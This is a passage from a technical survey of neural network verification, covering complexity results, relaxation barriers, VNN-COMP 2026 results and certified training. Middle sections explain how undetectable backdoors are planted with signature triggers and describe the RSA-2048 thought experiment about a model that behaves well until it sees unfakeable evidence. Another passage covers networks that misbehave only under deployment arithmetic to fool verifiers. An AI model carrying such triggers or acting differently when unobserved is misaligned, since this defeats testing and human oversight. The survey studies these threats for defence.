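and requires the result to be zero, which happens only if x is 0 or 1. With this repair the theorem holds, and simplifying the network hardly helps. The problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer (the example needs 11 ReLUs), and for deeper networks whose weights take only three different values. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because the verifier then has a fixed number of on-off patterns to try.

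Unless P = NP, no complete verifier is fast on every network. Unless NP = coNP, some true specifications also have no short proof in any proof system, although every false one has a short counterexample.

None of this shows that trained networks are hard to verify, since they aren't trained to encode difficult formulas. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied had 300 ReLUs each, which allows 2^300 patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, yet Reluplex proved several properties of them because it could ignore many of the ReLUs. A network's weights can affect the difficulty as much as its size does. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave an exact solver up to an hour per question on digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. For a network trained to be verifiable,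 the solver determined the exact share of test images that were vulnerable at a perturbation radius of 0.1. For an ordinarily trained network of the same size, at half that radius, it could establish only that the share was between 53% and 94%.

### The convex barrier

Incomplete verifiers avoid exponential time by accepting looser bounds. If they treat neurons one at a time, they can do no better than the linear program that puts a triangle around every ReLU, which is the convex barrier from the previous section. Salman and colleagues show that this limit applies to CROWN and most other fast verifiers of the time. They also extend Dvijotham and colleagues' result about multipliers from ReLU networks to networks with sigmoid, tanh and several other units.

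To measure how far this ceiling is from the truth, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly. They solved two for each hidden neuron, to find its tightest range, and then one for each wrong label. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives the share of MNIST test images that a network misclassifies or that an allowed change could make it misclassify. All three networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

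| Training | ε | Range from exact solver | Upper bound, best single-neuron relaxation | Upper bound, fast single-neuron method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On adversarial inputs | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To be verifiable | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first two rows, the extra computation closed less than half of the gap between the fast method and the exact solver's range. In the third row, there was little gap to close. Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius they could prove safe with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. For MNIST networks without verifiable training, the smallest successful attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius proved safe. This comparison used only ten images per dataset, and part of the difference could come from attacks that missed closer counterexamples.

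The barrier affects even a function as simple as the larger of two numbers. If x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, a network can compute the larger as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The upper line of the triangle relaxation then gives a bound of 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Rewriting the network can't fix this, because *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network computes the larger of two numbers in a way that gives single-neuron relaxations exact bounds on every box.

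A verifier can get past the barrier by keeping a neuron's inputs separate instead of first combining them into one number. Since x1 is at most 1, ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2, and the bound on the whole network falls to exactly 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time but considers that neuron's inputs jointly. In its experiments, a fast verifier built on this relaxation outperformed the best possible verifier under the original barrier.

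### What interval bounds can certify

Interval bounds are looser still, but their limits matter because the leading methods for training verifiable networks have relied on them. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, found a limit with only three data points. The points −2 and 2 have a negative label, and 0 has a positive one. The task is to prove the right label at every radius below 1, which is as far as each point can extend before it meets its neighbour. The network

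f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

does classify all these inputs correctly. Within a distance r of 0, however, intervals let both ReLUs equal r at once, so the lower bound is 1 − 2r and the proof fails from r = 0.5 onwards.

A better network can raise this limit, but Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network of any size or shape can reach 1. Any network that solves the task must output 0 at both −1 and 1, where its answer changes sign. They show that if a network gives the same output at two points, the bounds computed for some interval strictly between those points also include that output. The bounds around 0 therefore include the value 0 at some radius below 1, and the proof fails at that radius.

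Mirman and colleagues used this to explain why progress had stalled on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy was about 60% and ordinary accuracy above 95%. A 2020 theorem, which Baader and colleagues summarise, makes that explanation less convincing. It shows that for any continuous function and any margin of error, some ReLU network matches the function and has interval bounds correct to within that margin. A large enough network could therefore pass the three-point test at radius 0.99. Neither theorem shows whether training would find such a network.

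The limit is more serious for networks with one hidden layer. If points lie 2 apart with alternating labels, interval analysis can't certify any such network at radius 0.5 on nine or more points, or at radius 0.1 on 25 or more. For any number of points, some networks are robust even though interval analysis can't prove it.

### Why joint relaxations still need splitting

Bounding neurons together gives exact answers for the larger-of-two-numbers function and for the worked example in the previous section. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that it can't do so for every network. In their example, the first layer has two outputs, u1 and u2. One input produces the pair (2, 0) and another produces (0, 2). Every convex set that contains both pairs also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which no input produces.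 The remaining layers compute

|u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|.

The true minimum is 1, but the value at the midpoint is 0, so no layer-by-layer relaxation can prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the final weights by 1,000 makes the error in the bound at least 1,000.

Relaxations that span several layers have the same weakness, because extra layers that only copy their inputs can separate the two halves of the network. A convex relaxation of the entire network would be exact, but computing it is no easier than solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues formalised all their proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

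Complete verifiers therefore still need to split problems into cases. With the best layer-by-layer joint relaxation, the worst-case number of cases is never higher than with single-neuron bounds, and for some networks it is exponentially lower. This may not save time, because joint bounds take long to compute, which is why Shmuel and Katz use them for only a small selection of neurons.

### Counting failures

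A verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but measuring how common failures are requires counting them all. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that exact counting is #P-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for counting problems. The proof reuses the encoding of formulas as networks, because each satisfying assignment corresponds to one violating input. The formula above is true for 10 of its 16 assignments, so the repaired network has 10 counterexamples.

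Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. If every clause has two terms instead of three, a fast algorithm finds a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, but counting all the satisfying assignments is still #P-complete.

An approximate count is often enough. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that gives probabilistic bounds in a fraction of the time an exact count takes. If failures are common, plain sampling also works, and a few hundred random inputs can distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 20%. For very rare failures, sampling is again limited by the 3/n rule.

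### Backdoors that black-box tests cannot detect

Some rare failures cannot be found by any efficient search. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays a dishonest contractor to train a classifier. The contractor plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the classifier's answer when the input contains a secret signal.

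The construction assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The contractor trains a normal classifier and adds a component that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the classifier's answer. Otherwise the model behaves exactly like the normal one. A tester who sees only the model's outputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ.

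A statistical bound on this model's failure probability would still be correct because ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, but the person who holds the key can deliberately choose inputs that do.

An inspector who opened the network might notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore construct a second kind of backdoor, as a proof of concept, for certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The contractor follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers. This backdoor is undetectable even to someone with all the weights and the training data, though this also rests on standard cryptographic assumptions.

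These theorems are about detecting backdoors, which a proof of robustness doesn't require. If a sound verifier proves that no allowed change to an image alters the answer, no backdoor can work within that range of changes. If the verifier returns "unknown", however, the customer can't tell whether the cause is a backdoor or a loose bound. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2025) studies ways to remove backdoors without detecting them.

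### The factoring thought experiment

A model might conceivably acquire such a trigger without a dishonest contractor. The AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger have discussed a thought experiment based on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. In it, a model behaves well on every input except those that contain the number's two prime factors. The model can recognise the factors by multiplying them, but a tester would have to factor the number to construct such an input. The worry is that a capable model with the wrong goals might behave well until it saw evidence that no tester could have faked.

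Adversarial training can't remove this behaviour, because it needs a failing input to train on. A sound verifier can't prove that the model is safe on every input, because the factors exist and the claim is therefore false. A complete verifier would eventually have to return a counterexample, and would factor RSA-2048 in doing so. The example shows that such a failure is possible in principle, but it isn't evidence that training produces one.

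One proposed reply, often called relaxed adversarial training, is to search over descriptions of inputs or over the model's internal states instead of searching for the input itself. The tester could take a description such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" and estimate how the model would behave on an input that fits it. Or, if one hidden unit is active only when the multiplication check succeeds, the tester can switch that unit on directly and run the rest of the network without knowing the factors.

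Both versions can raise false alarms, as a relaxation can. An internal state may lead to a bad output even though no input produces that state, like the midpoint (1, 1) in Mao and colleagues' example. Any model able to produce a harmful output probably has some internal state that leads to one, so a requirement that every state lead to good behaviour may be impossible to satisfy. Excluding states that no input produces brings back the original difficulty, because deciding whether any input produces a given state is also NP-hard in general. Searching over descriptions requires someone to understand the model's internal workings well enough to predict what it would do on an input that nobody can show it. Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor suggests that, at least in some models, even full access to the weights may not be enough for this.

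## What the yearly verification competitions measured

Exponential worst cases don't determine how well verifiers handle the networks people actually train. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested this every year since 2020 by running rival tools on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results of the latest round.

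Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. All tools read networks in the ONNX format and specifications in the VNN-LIB format. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines of equal cost, and each team picks a machine with either many processor cores or a GPU. The time limit is 20 seconds for a small text classifier and averages 20 minutes for the largest image network.

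A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. The organisers then rescale the points to give the best tool on each benchmark 100, so a benchmark of 12 instances about controllers counts as much as one with 1,080 instances about sentences.

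This rescaling is one reason scores from different years can't be compared. A tool's score depends on the best rival of that year, and the benchmarks and rules also change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a main track of 16 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 1,600. In 2026 it was 2,400. Ranks can't be safely compared across years either. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, although both reports list the same version of its code. By 2026, a strong new tool had entered and PyRAT had moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

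### Thirteen tools in 2026

Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The main or "regular" track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total.

| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Total solved | Wrong or unsupported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
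| NNV | 963 | 1,028 | 1,991 | 0 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 898 | 878 | 1,776 | 1 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | 1,022 | 1,026 | 2,048 | 0 | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | 1,045 | 632 | 1,677 | 0 | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 | 14 | 665.3 |
| ACT | 759 | 799 | 1,558 | 10 | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 695 | 683 | 1,378 | 58 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 355 | 204 | 559 | 2 | 450.8 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 955 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and has won the competition every year since 2021. SuperSimple, which solved 46%, is a deliberately minimal tool that Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline. It runs projected gradient descent to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. On these benchmarks, then, a standard attack finds most of the failures that anyone can find, and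 the more elaborate methods are needed mainly for proofs.

All the tools' totals are somewhat inflated, because nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark of text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the other instances, and SuperSimple solved 32%. SuperSimple also helps identify benchmarks that have become too easy. For example, it solved 149 of the 150 malware-classifier instances.

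Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the newcomer, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes from instructions in ordinary language. They say it combines known techniques, including bound propagation, α-CROWN-style slope adjustment and mixed-integer solving, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". Vibecheck won or shared first place on 15 of the 24 benchmarks, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

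Bak was already an expert, and his group's older verifier, nnenum, also competed in 2026 and came eleventh. Vibecheck is therefore good evidence that an expert directing an AI agent can rebuild most of the state of the art in two months, whereas α,β-CROWN builds on papers going back to 2018. It is weaker evidence about what a newcomer could do, or about whether the agent contributed new methods.

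### Size and difficulty

Researchers often describe progress in verification in terms of scale, usually meaning the number of parameters (the weights and constants adjusted during training). The networks in the 2026 benchmarks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table shows six of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by PyRAT |
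|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 139 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 88 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

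Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any instances for the smallest network in the table, a drone controller, while α,β-CROWN proved every instance for the largest, VGG-16. The input sets explain much of this difference. The controller instances cover whole regions of the drone's possible states, whereas some of the VGG-16 instances let only a single pixel change. A change that small leaves most ReLUs fixed on or off, so few of them need to be approximated or split, even in a large network.

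MetaRoom, a benchmark about indoor robots, has even smaller input sets. It tests whether a classifier's output stays the same when the camera shifts by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, yet eight tools proved at least 90 of the 100 instances. The proofs are sound, but they cover such small movements that they guarantee very little about a camera on a moving robot.

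The type of unit also affects how hard a network is to verify. The traffic-sign networks restrict weights and activations to −1 and 1, so their units' output jumps between two values instead of bending like a ReLU's, and straight lines enclose a jump poorly. No tool proved any of the 45 instances, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, some of which allow each pixel to change by as much as 15 brightness steps. The vision transformers, image classifiers that use the same kind of attention layers as language models, contain products and exponentials that are also hard to enclose. The designers had to shrink these networks to two or three layers, and they correctly label only about 60% of even unaltered images.

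The ReluSplitter benchmark is designed to make networks harder to verify without changing the function they compute. A program takes a network and a specification from an earlier competition and rewrites the network to have more unstable ReLUs. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 120 instances. SuperSimple, which can't split a problem into subproblems, completed 28 of the 96 proofs.

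Training can make a large network easier to verify. The CIFAR-100 networks are far larger than the transformers, but their designers used CROWN's own bounds during training, which pushes a network towards weights for which those bounds are tight. Salman and colleagues found a similar contrast between digit classifiers of identical size. It is therefore hard to judge what a verifier can do from a network's parameter count without also knowing the input set and the training method.

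### Who sets the questions

Participants propose many of the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed seven of the 24, alone or with others, but the scores don't show that this gave the tool an advantage. On those seven benchmarks, α,β-CROWN scored about 644 points and Vibecheck scored 646. α,β-CROWN's lead came entirely from the other 17, where it scored 100 on each.

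The choice of instances matters more for interpreting the results. For CIFAR-100, the designers removed every image that plain CROWN could prove safe, which is why SuperSimple has no proofs there. The 127 proofs out of 200 are therefore not a certified accuracy, which could be much higher or lower for these networks. The designers filter instances to separate stronger tools from weaker ones, so the share solved compares the tools but doesn't measure the safety of any class of networks.

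Until recently, the file format, VNN-LIB, also limited which properties a benchmark could state. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) criticised the old version as not expressive enough. That version had no direct way to compare two runs of the same network, for example to state that the output never falls when an input rises, so designers had to build such comparisons into the network itself. The 2026 version allows them. One of the first benchmarks to use it contains 50 such properties of the ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

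Teams also tune their tools. NNV's developers, for example, choose the sequence of methods to suit each benchmark, though NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. The best verifiers have many settings, and Kaulen wrote SuperSimple partly to show what someone without specialist knowledge could expect. An engineer with a new network and no time to learn those settings may get results between SuperSimple's and the winner's. Reducing tuning is one of Ladner and colleagues' aims for future years.

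### Wrong answers

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no comparable test for a proof, so a claimed proof counts as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample.

SobolBox scored points this way without proving anything. It samples inputs, searches for the extremes of the output, and reports "proved" if nothing in the estimated range breaks the specification. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but they earned credit for 204 proofs in the main track. On a benchmark of image generators, SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. Its only two wrong answers were also on that benchmark.

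ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT came tenth overall and proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 instances, though it may have a technique for transformers that the other tools lack. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. If some of ACT's 200 proofs were false, the organizers would probably not have noticed.

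Two benchmarks exist to catch such errors. SAT ReLU turns random logical formulas into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Fifty of the formulas are satisfiable and 50 are not, so the right answers are known in advance. Four tools got all 100 right. SoundnessBench plants counterexamples that projected gradient descent struggles to find. Of its 60 instances, Vibecheck refuted 39, proved 14 and left seven undecided. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, refuted 45, proved 14 and got one wrong, its only error in the main track. NeuralSAT made eight errors on the same benchmark.

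Perhaps only a few of the 1,135 errors in the main track were false proofs, because the count also includes counterexamples that were missing or failed the check. Agate made 955 of the errors, and its developer, David Shriver, reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Agate made 661 errors on the text classifiers, where 662 instances have counterexamples, so it had probably reached the right verdict in most of these cases.

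Researchers also look for faults in verifiers outside the competition. In *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed instances whose answers they could work out mathematically. They found several problems with numerical tolerances and a programming bug in widely used verifiers. ACT includes a check that takes less work: it runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether every value falls inside the range the verifier calculated for it. A single value outside its range shows that the bounds are wrong, but the check can miss errors because it only covers the sampled inputs.

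### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Many verification methods reason about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation, and the result can depend on the order. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

because rounding loses the 1, while

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Two machines that add up the terms in a layer in different orders can therefore compute different outputs for the same input, and a counterexample found on one may not work on the other.

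Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by no more than a small tolerance, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. In the two-ReLU network from the section on verifiers, y is at most 2 when both inputs are between −1 and 1, so the claim "y never exceeds 2.0001" is true. But if inputs may exceed these limits by 0.0001, x1 = 1.0001 and x2 = 0 is an accepted counterexample, because it gives y = 2.0002.

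Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the stated set, and the organisers recompute the output with one fixed version of the software. If that output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns its points but doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. This seems to have happened at least once. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances in the smaller "extended" track, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples, and neither lost any points. Because these add up to 51, at least one instance must have counted as both proved and refuted.

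For an honestly trained network, rounding errors matter mainly when the worst case is very close to the limit, but a dishonest developer can exploit them. Researchers have built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and misbehave only under deployment conditions. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tried.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculation by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers promise soundness under floating-point arithmetic, but in 2026 they limited that promise to CPUs, and that year PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU. However, the deployed network also has rounding errors, which depend on the program that runs it.

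One response is to verify that program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) applies software verifiers, which are tools for checking ordinary program code, to neural networks written as floating-point code. This brings the proof closer to what the computer does, but some of the algebra that bound propagation relies on no longer holds. The linear bound in the two-ReLU example depended on two x2 terms cancelling. After rounding they may not cancel exactly, so a proof about the code has to account for the remainder in every such sum.

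### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier is a large program, and its users currently have to trust all of it. It could instead output its proof as a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues list this kind of proof checking as a long-term goal for the competition.

For a single case, the certificate can be a short list of numbers. Take the two-ReLU network again, with both ReLUs active, and suppose that y could reach 2.5. The case then requires

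y ≥ 2.5, y = 2·x1, x1 ≤ 1.

Multiplying the last inequality by 2 and substituting gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. The certificate consists of the multipliers, and the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm the contradiction. It can use exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. Farkas' lemma, a classic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no solution. For a complete proof, the checker also confirms that the cases together cover every allowed input.

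Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker of this kind for the proofs that Marabou produces. They wrote it in Imandra, a system for both writing programs and proving them correct, so that users don't have to take the checker's correctness on trust. They also hope it will let mathematicians' proof assistants use results from neural network verifiers, as many already do with results from general-purpose logic solvers.

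Certificates will be harder to obtain for the largest proofs. The drone-stability proofs that Zhou and colleagues completed each went through more than a billion cases, and a certificate of this kind needs an entry for every case the verifier closes. Bound propagation helps because any allowed slopes and multipliers give a valid bound, so a GPU can find them in fast, rounded arithmetic and leave only the final sum for the checker to calculate exactly. The certificate still covers only the network as a mathematical formula, and rounding in the deployed program needs a separate argument.

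## Experiments on training networks to be verifiable

Training with CROWN's bounds made the competition's CIFAR-100 networks easier to verify. This approach, called certified training, changes the network instead of the verifier. Its main drawback is that the resulting networks make more mistakes on unaltered images.

### Training on a bound

Training reduces a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the right label a much higher score than any other. Robust training tries to reduce the worst loss that any allowed perturbation could cause, averaged over the training examples. Computing that worst loss exactly is as hard as complete verification, so developers use a substitute. Adversarial training uses the highest loss that an attack finds, which may underestimate the worst loss, while certified training uses a verifier's upper bound, which may overestimate it.

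Suppose a classifier has two labels and its loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the correct label's score minus the wrong one's. On an unaltered image the margin is 3 and the loss is 0.05. An attack lowers the margin to 1, which raises the loss to 0.31. Interval bounds guarantee only that the margin stays above −2, where the loss would be 2.13, so the true worst-case loss is between 0.31 and 2.13. Adversarial training reduces the loss found by the attack, while certified training reduces the upper bound. Once that bound falls below 0.69, the margin is guaranteed to be positive, which proves that no allowed alteration of the image changes its label.

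Wong and Kolter trained networks to be verifiable in 2017, using linear bounds. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues switched to interval bounds, which take less computation. The width of an interval grows with the absolute size of the weights, so training with these bounds favours small weights and discourages large terms that cancel each other. This training was unstable at first. According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the original remedy was to start with the ordinary loss, then raise the perturbation radius over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the bound.

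Most recent methods mix the two substitutes. MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, minimises

α·(loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α)·(loss from an attack).

With α = 0.1, the example gives 0.49. This is not a sound bound, but training doesn't need one because a verifier supplies the proof afterward. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only on a small box around the worst point the attack found.

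The best mixture gives the bound little weight. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports results for values of α, the bound's weight, between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. The method resembles MTL-IBP, except that the attack term trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained one. Lowering α raised accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed.

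### Why looser bounds train better networks

Tighter bounds prove more about a finished network, but training with them usually doesn't produce a better one. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same small digit-recognition network with five kinds of bound. The tightness score in the table measures how much each kind could prove about an ordinarily trained network.

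| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for unstable ReLUs only) | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN for the last step, intervals before it | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (two parallel lines per ReLU) | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

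Jovanović and colleagues prove that a strictly tighter bound could never do worse if training always found the best possible weights. When a tighter bound does do worse, the cause must therefore be in the search for weights. They attribute the problem to two properties of the loss.

One is continuity. Suppose a ReLU receives z = x + w, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a constant that training can adjust. CROWN's usual rule uses 0 as the lower line when the range of z extends at least as far below zero as above it, and uses the line z otherwise. When w is just below zero, the lower bound on the output is 0. When w is just above zero, the bound drops to about −1, although the true minimum is still 0. Training follows the slope of the loss, which doesn't reflect this drop. The interval bound is 0 in both cases.

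The other property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If training moves the first layer's weights along a straight line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly, while CROWN's bounds change as a ratio of polynomials. By the paper's worst-case formula, the degree of these polynomials can reach 60,000 for two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

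The table alone can't separate these causes, but another of their experiments nearly isolates the effect of continuity. They loosened interval bounds and added different numbers of jumps while keeping tightness roughly equal. At one setting, the version with the fewest jumps reached 78.3% certified accuracy and the version with the most reached 11.3%, no better than giving every image the same label. A smooth version, looser than either, reached 73.4%. They also tried to repair the tight bounds, but changes that improved one property tended to damage another, and none of the modified bounds beat plain intervals.

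### What the 2026 networks achieve

For the 2026 verification competition, Kaulen contributed six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

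| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.2% |
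| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.4% |

At 8/255, the verifier settled nearly every case, so a better verifier could raise either network's certified accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The low certified accuracy there is due to the networks. At 2/255, the verifier's limitations matter much more. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy but the higher upper limit on what a better verifier could certify, so it is unclear which network is more robust.

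Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 cases reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, using about 35 days of computing time. Most of this computation may be unnecessary for comparing training methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found that a 100-second limit left their CIFAR-10 comparisons unchanged and cut the verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

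Progress since 2018 has been much greater at small radii than at large ones. In Melis and colleagues' comparison at a radius of 2/255, well-tuned interval training certifies 55.99% of CIFAR-10 images, while their own method certifies 65.08% and raises standard accuracy from 67.49% to 79.21%. At 8/255, the two methods certify 35.28% and 35.84%. Kaulen and colleagues likewise conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. They also found that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images instead, the results were worse in every comparison, so published figures probably somewhat overstate certified accuracy on new images.

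### The gap to accuracy under attack

Networks trained only against attacks score far higher, but their robustness is not proven. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with a standard set of four attacks. The best one at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 gets 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked images right. Its accuracy on attacked images is more than twice the certified accuracy of the MTL-IBP networks.

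These networks differ in size and training data as well as method. Melis and colleagues compare two networks of identical design, again at 8/255:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The "about 0" is based on only ten images, and the verifier reached no answer on any of them within 1,000 seconds. When the network design is the same, certified training lowers accuracy by 5 points under attack and 20 points on unaltered images. Much of the larger gap therefore seems to arise because adversarial training can exploit bigger networks and more data. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The 98 networks Bunzel lists for this radius average 12 points below the best ordinary classifier and about 8 points below ordinary networks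 of the same or a similar design.

More data has helped certified training only a little. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added up to ten million computer-generated images to CIFAR-10's 50,000. The best certified accuracy at 8/255 rose by 1.39 points, to 41.78%, and adding ten million images instead of five million made little difference. Greater width didn't help the competition networks at 8/255.

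That 41.78% came from SortNet, one of a family of networks designed so that each layer can stretch distances by at most a known factor. Multiplying these factors gives a limit L for the whole network, called a Lipschitz constant. If the gap between the two highest scores is g, no change to the input with Euclidean length below g/(√2·L) can alter the answer. With L = 1 and g = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that this certificate needs only one ordinary run of the network and no separate verifier.

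Networks in this family seem to improve with size. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained such networks with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by up to 8% at a Euclidean radius of 1. But that radius is small for images this large. A change of length 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, moves each value by less than 1/255 of the brightness range, so the result doesn't show that larger networks would close the gap at 8/255 per pixel.

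### Randomised smoothing

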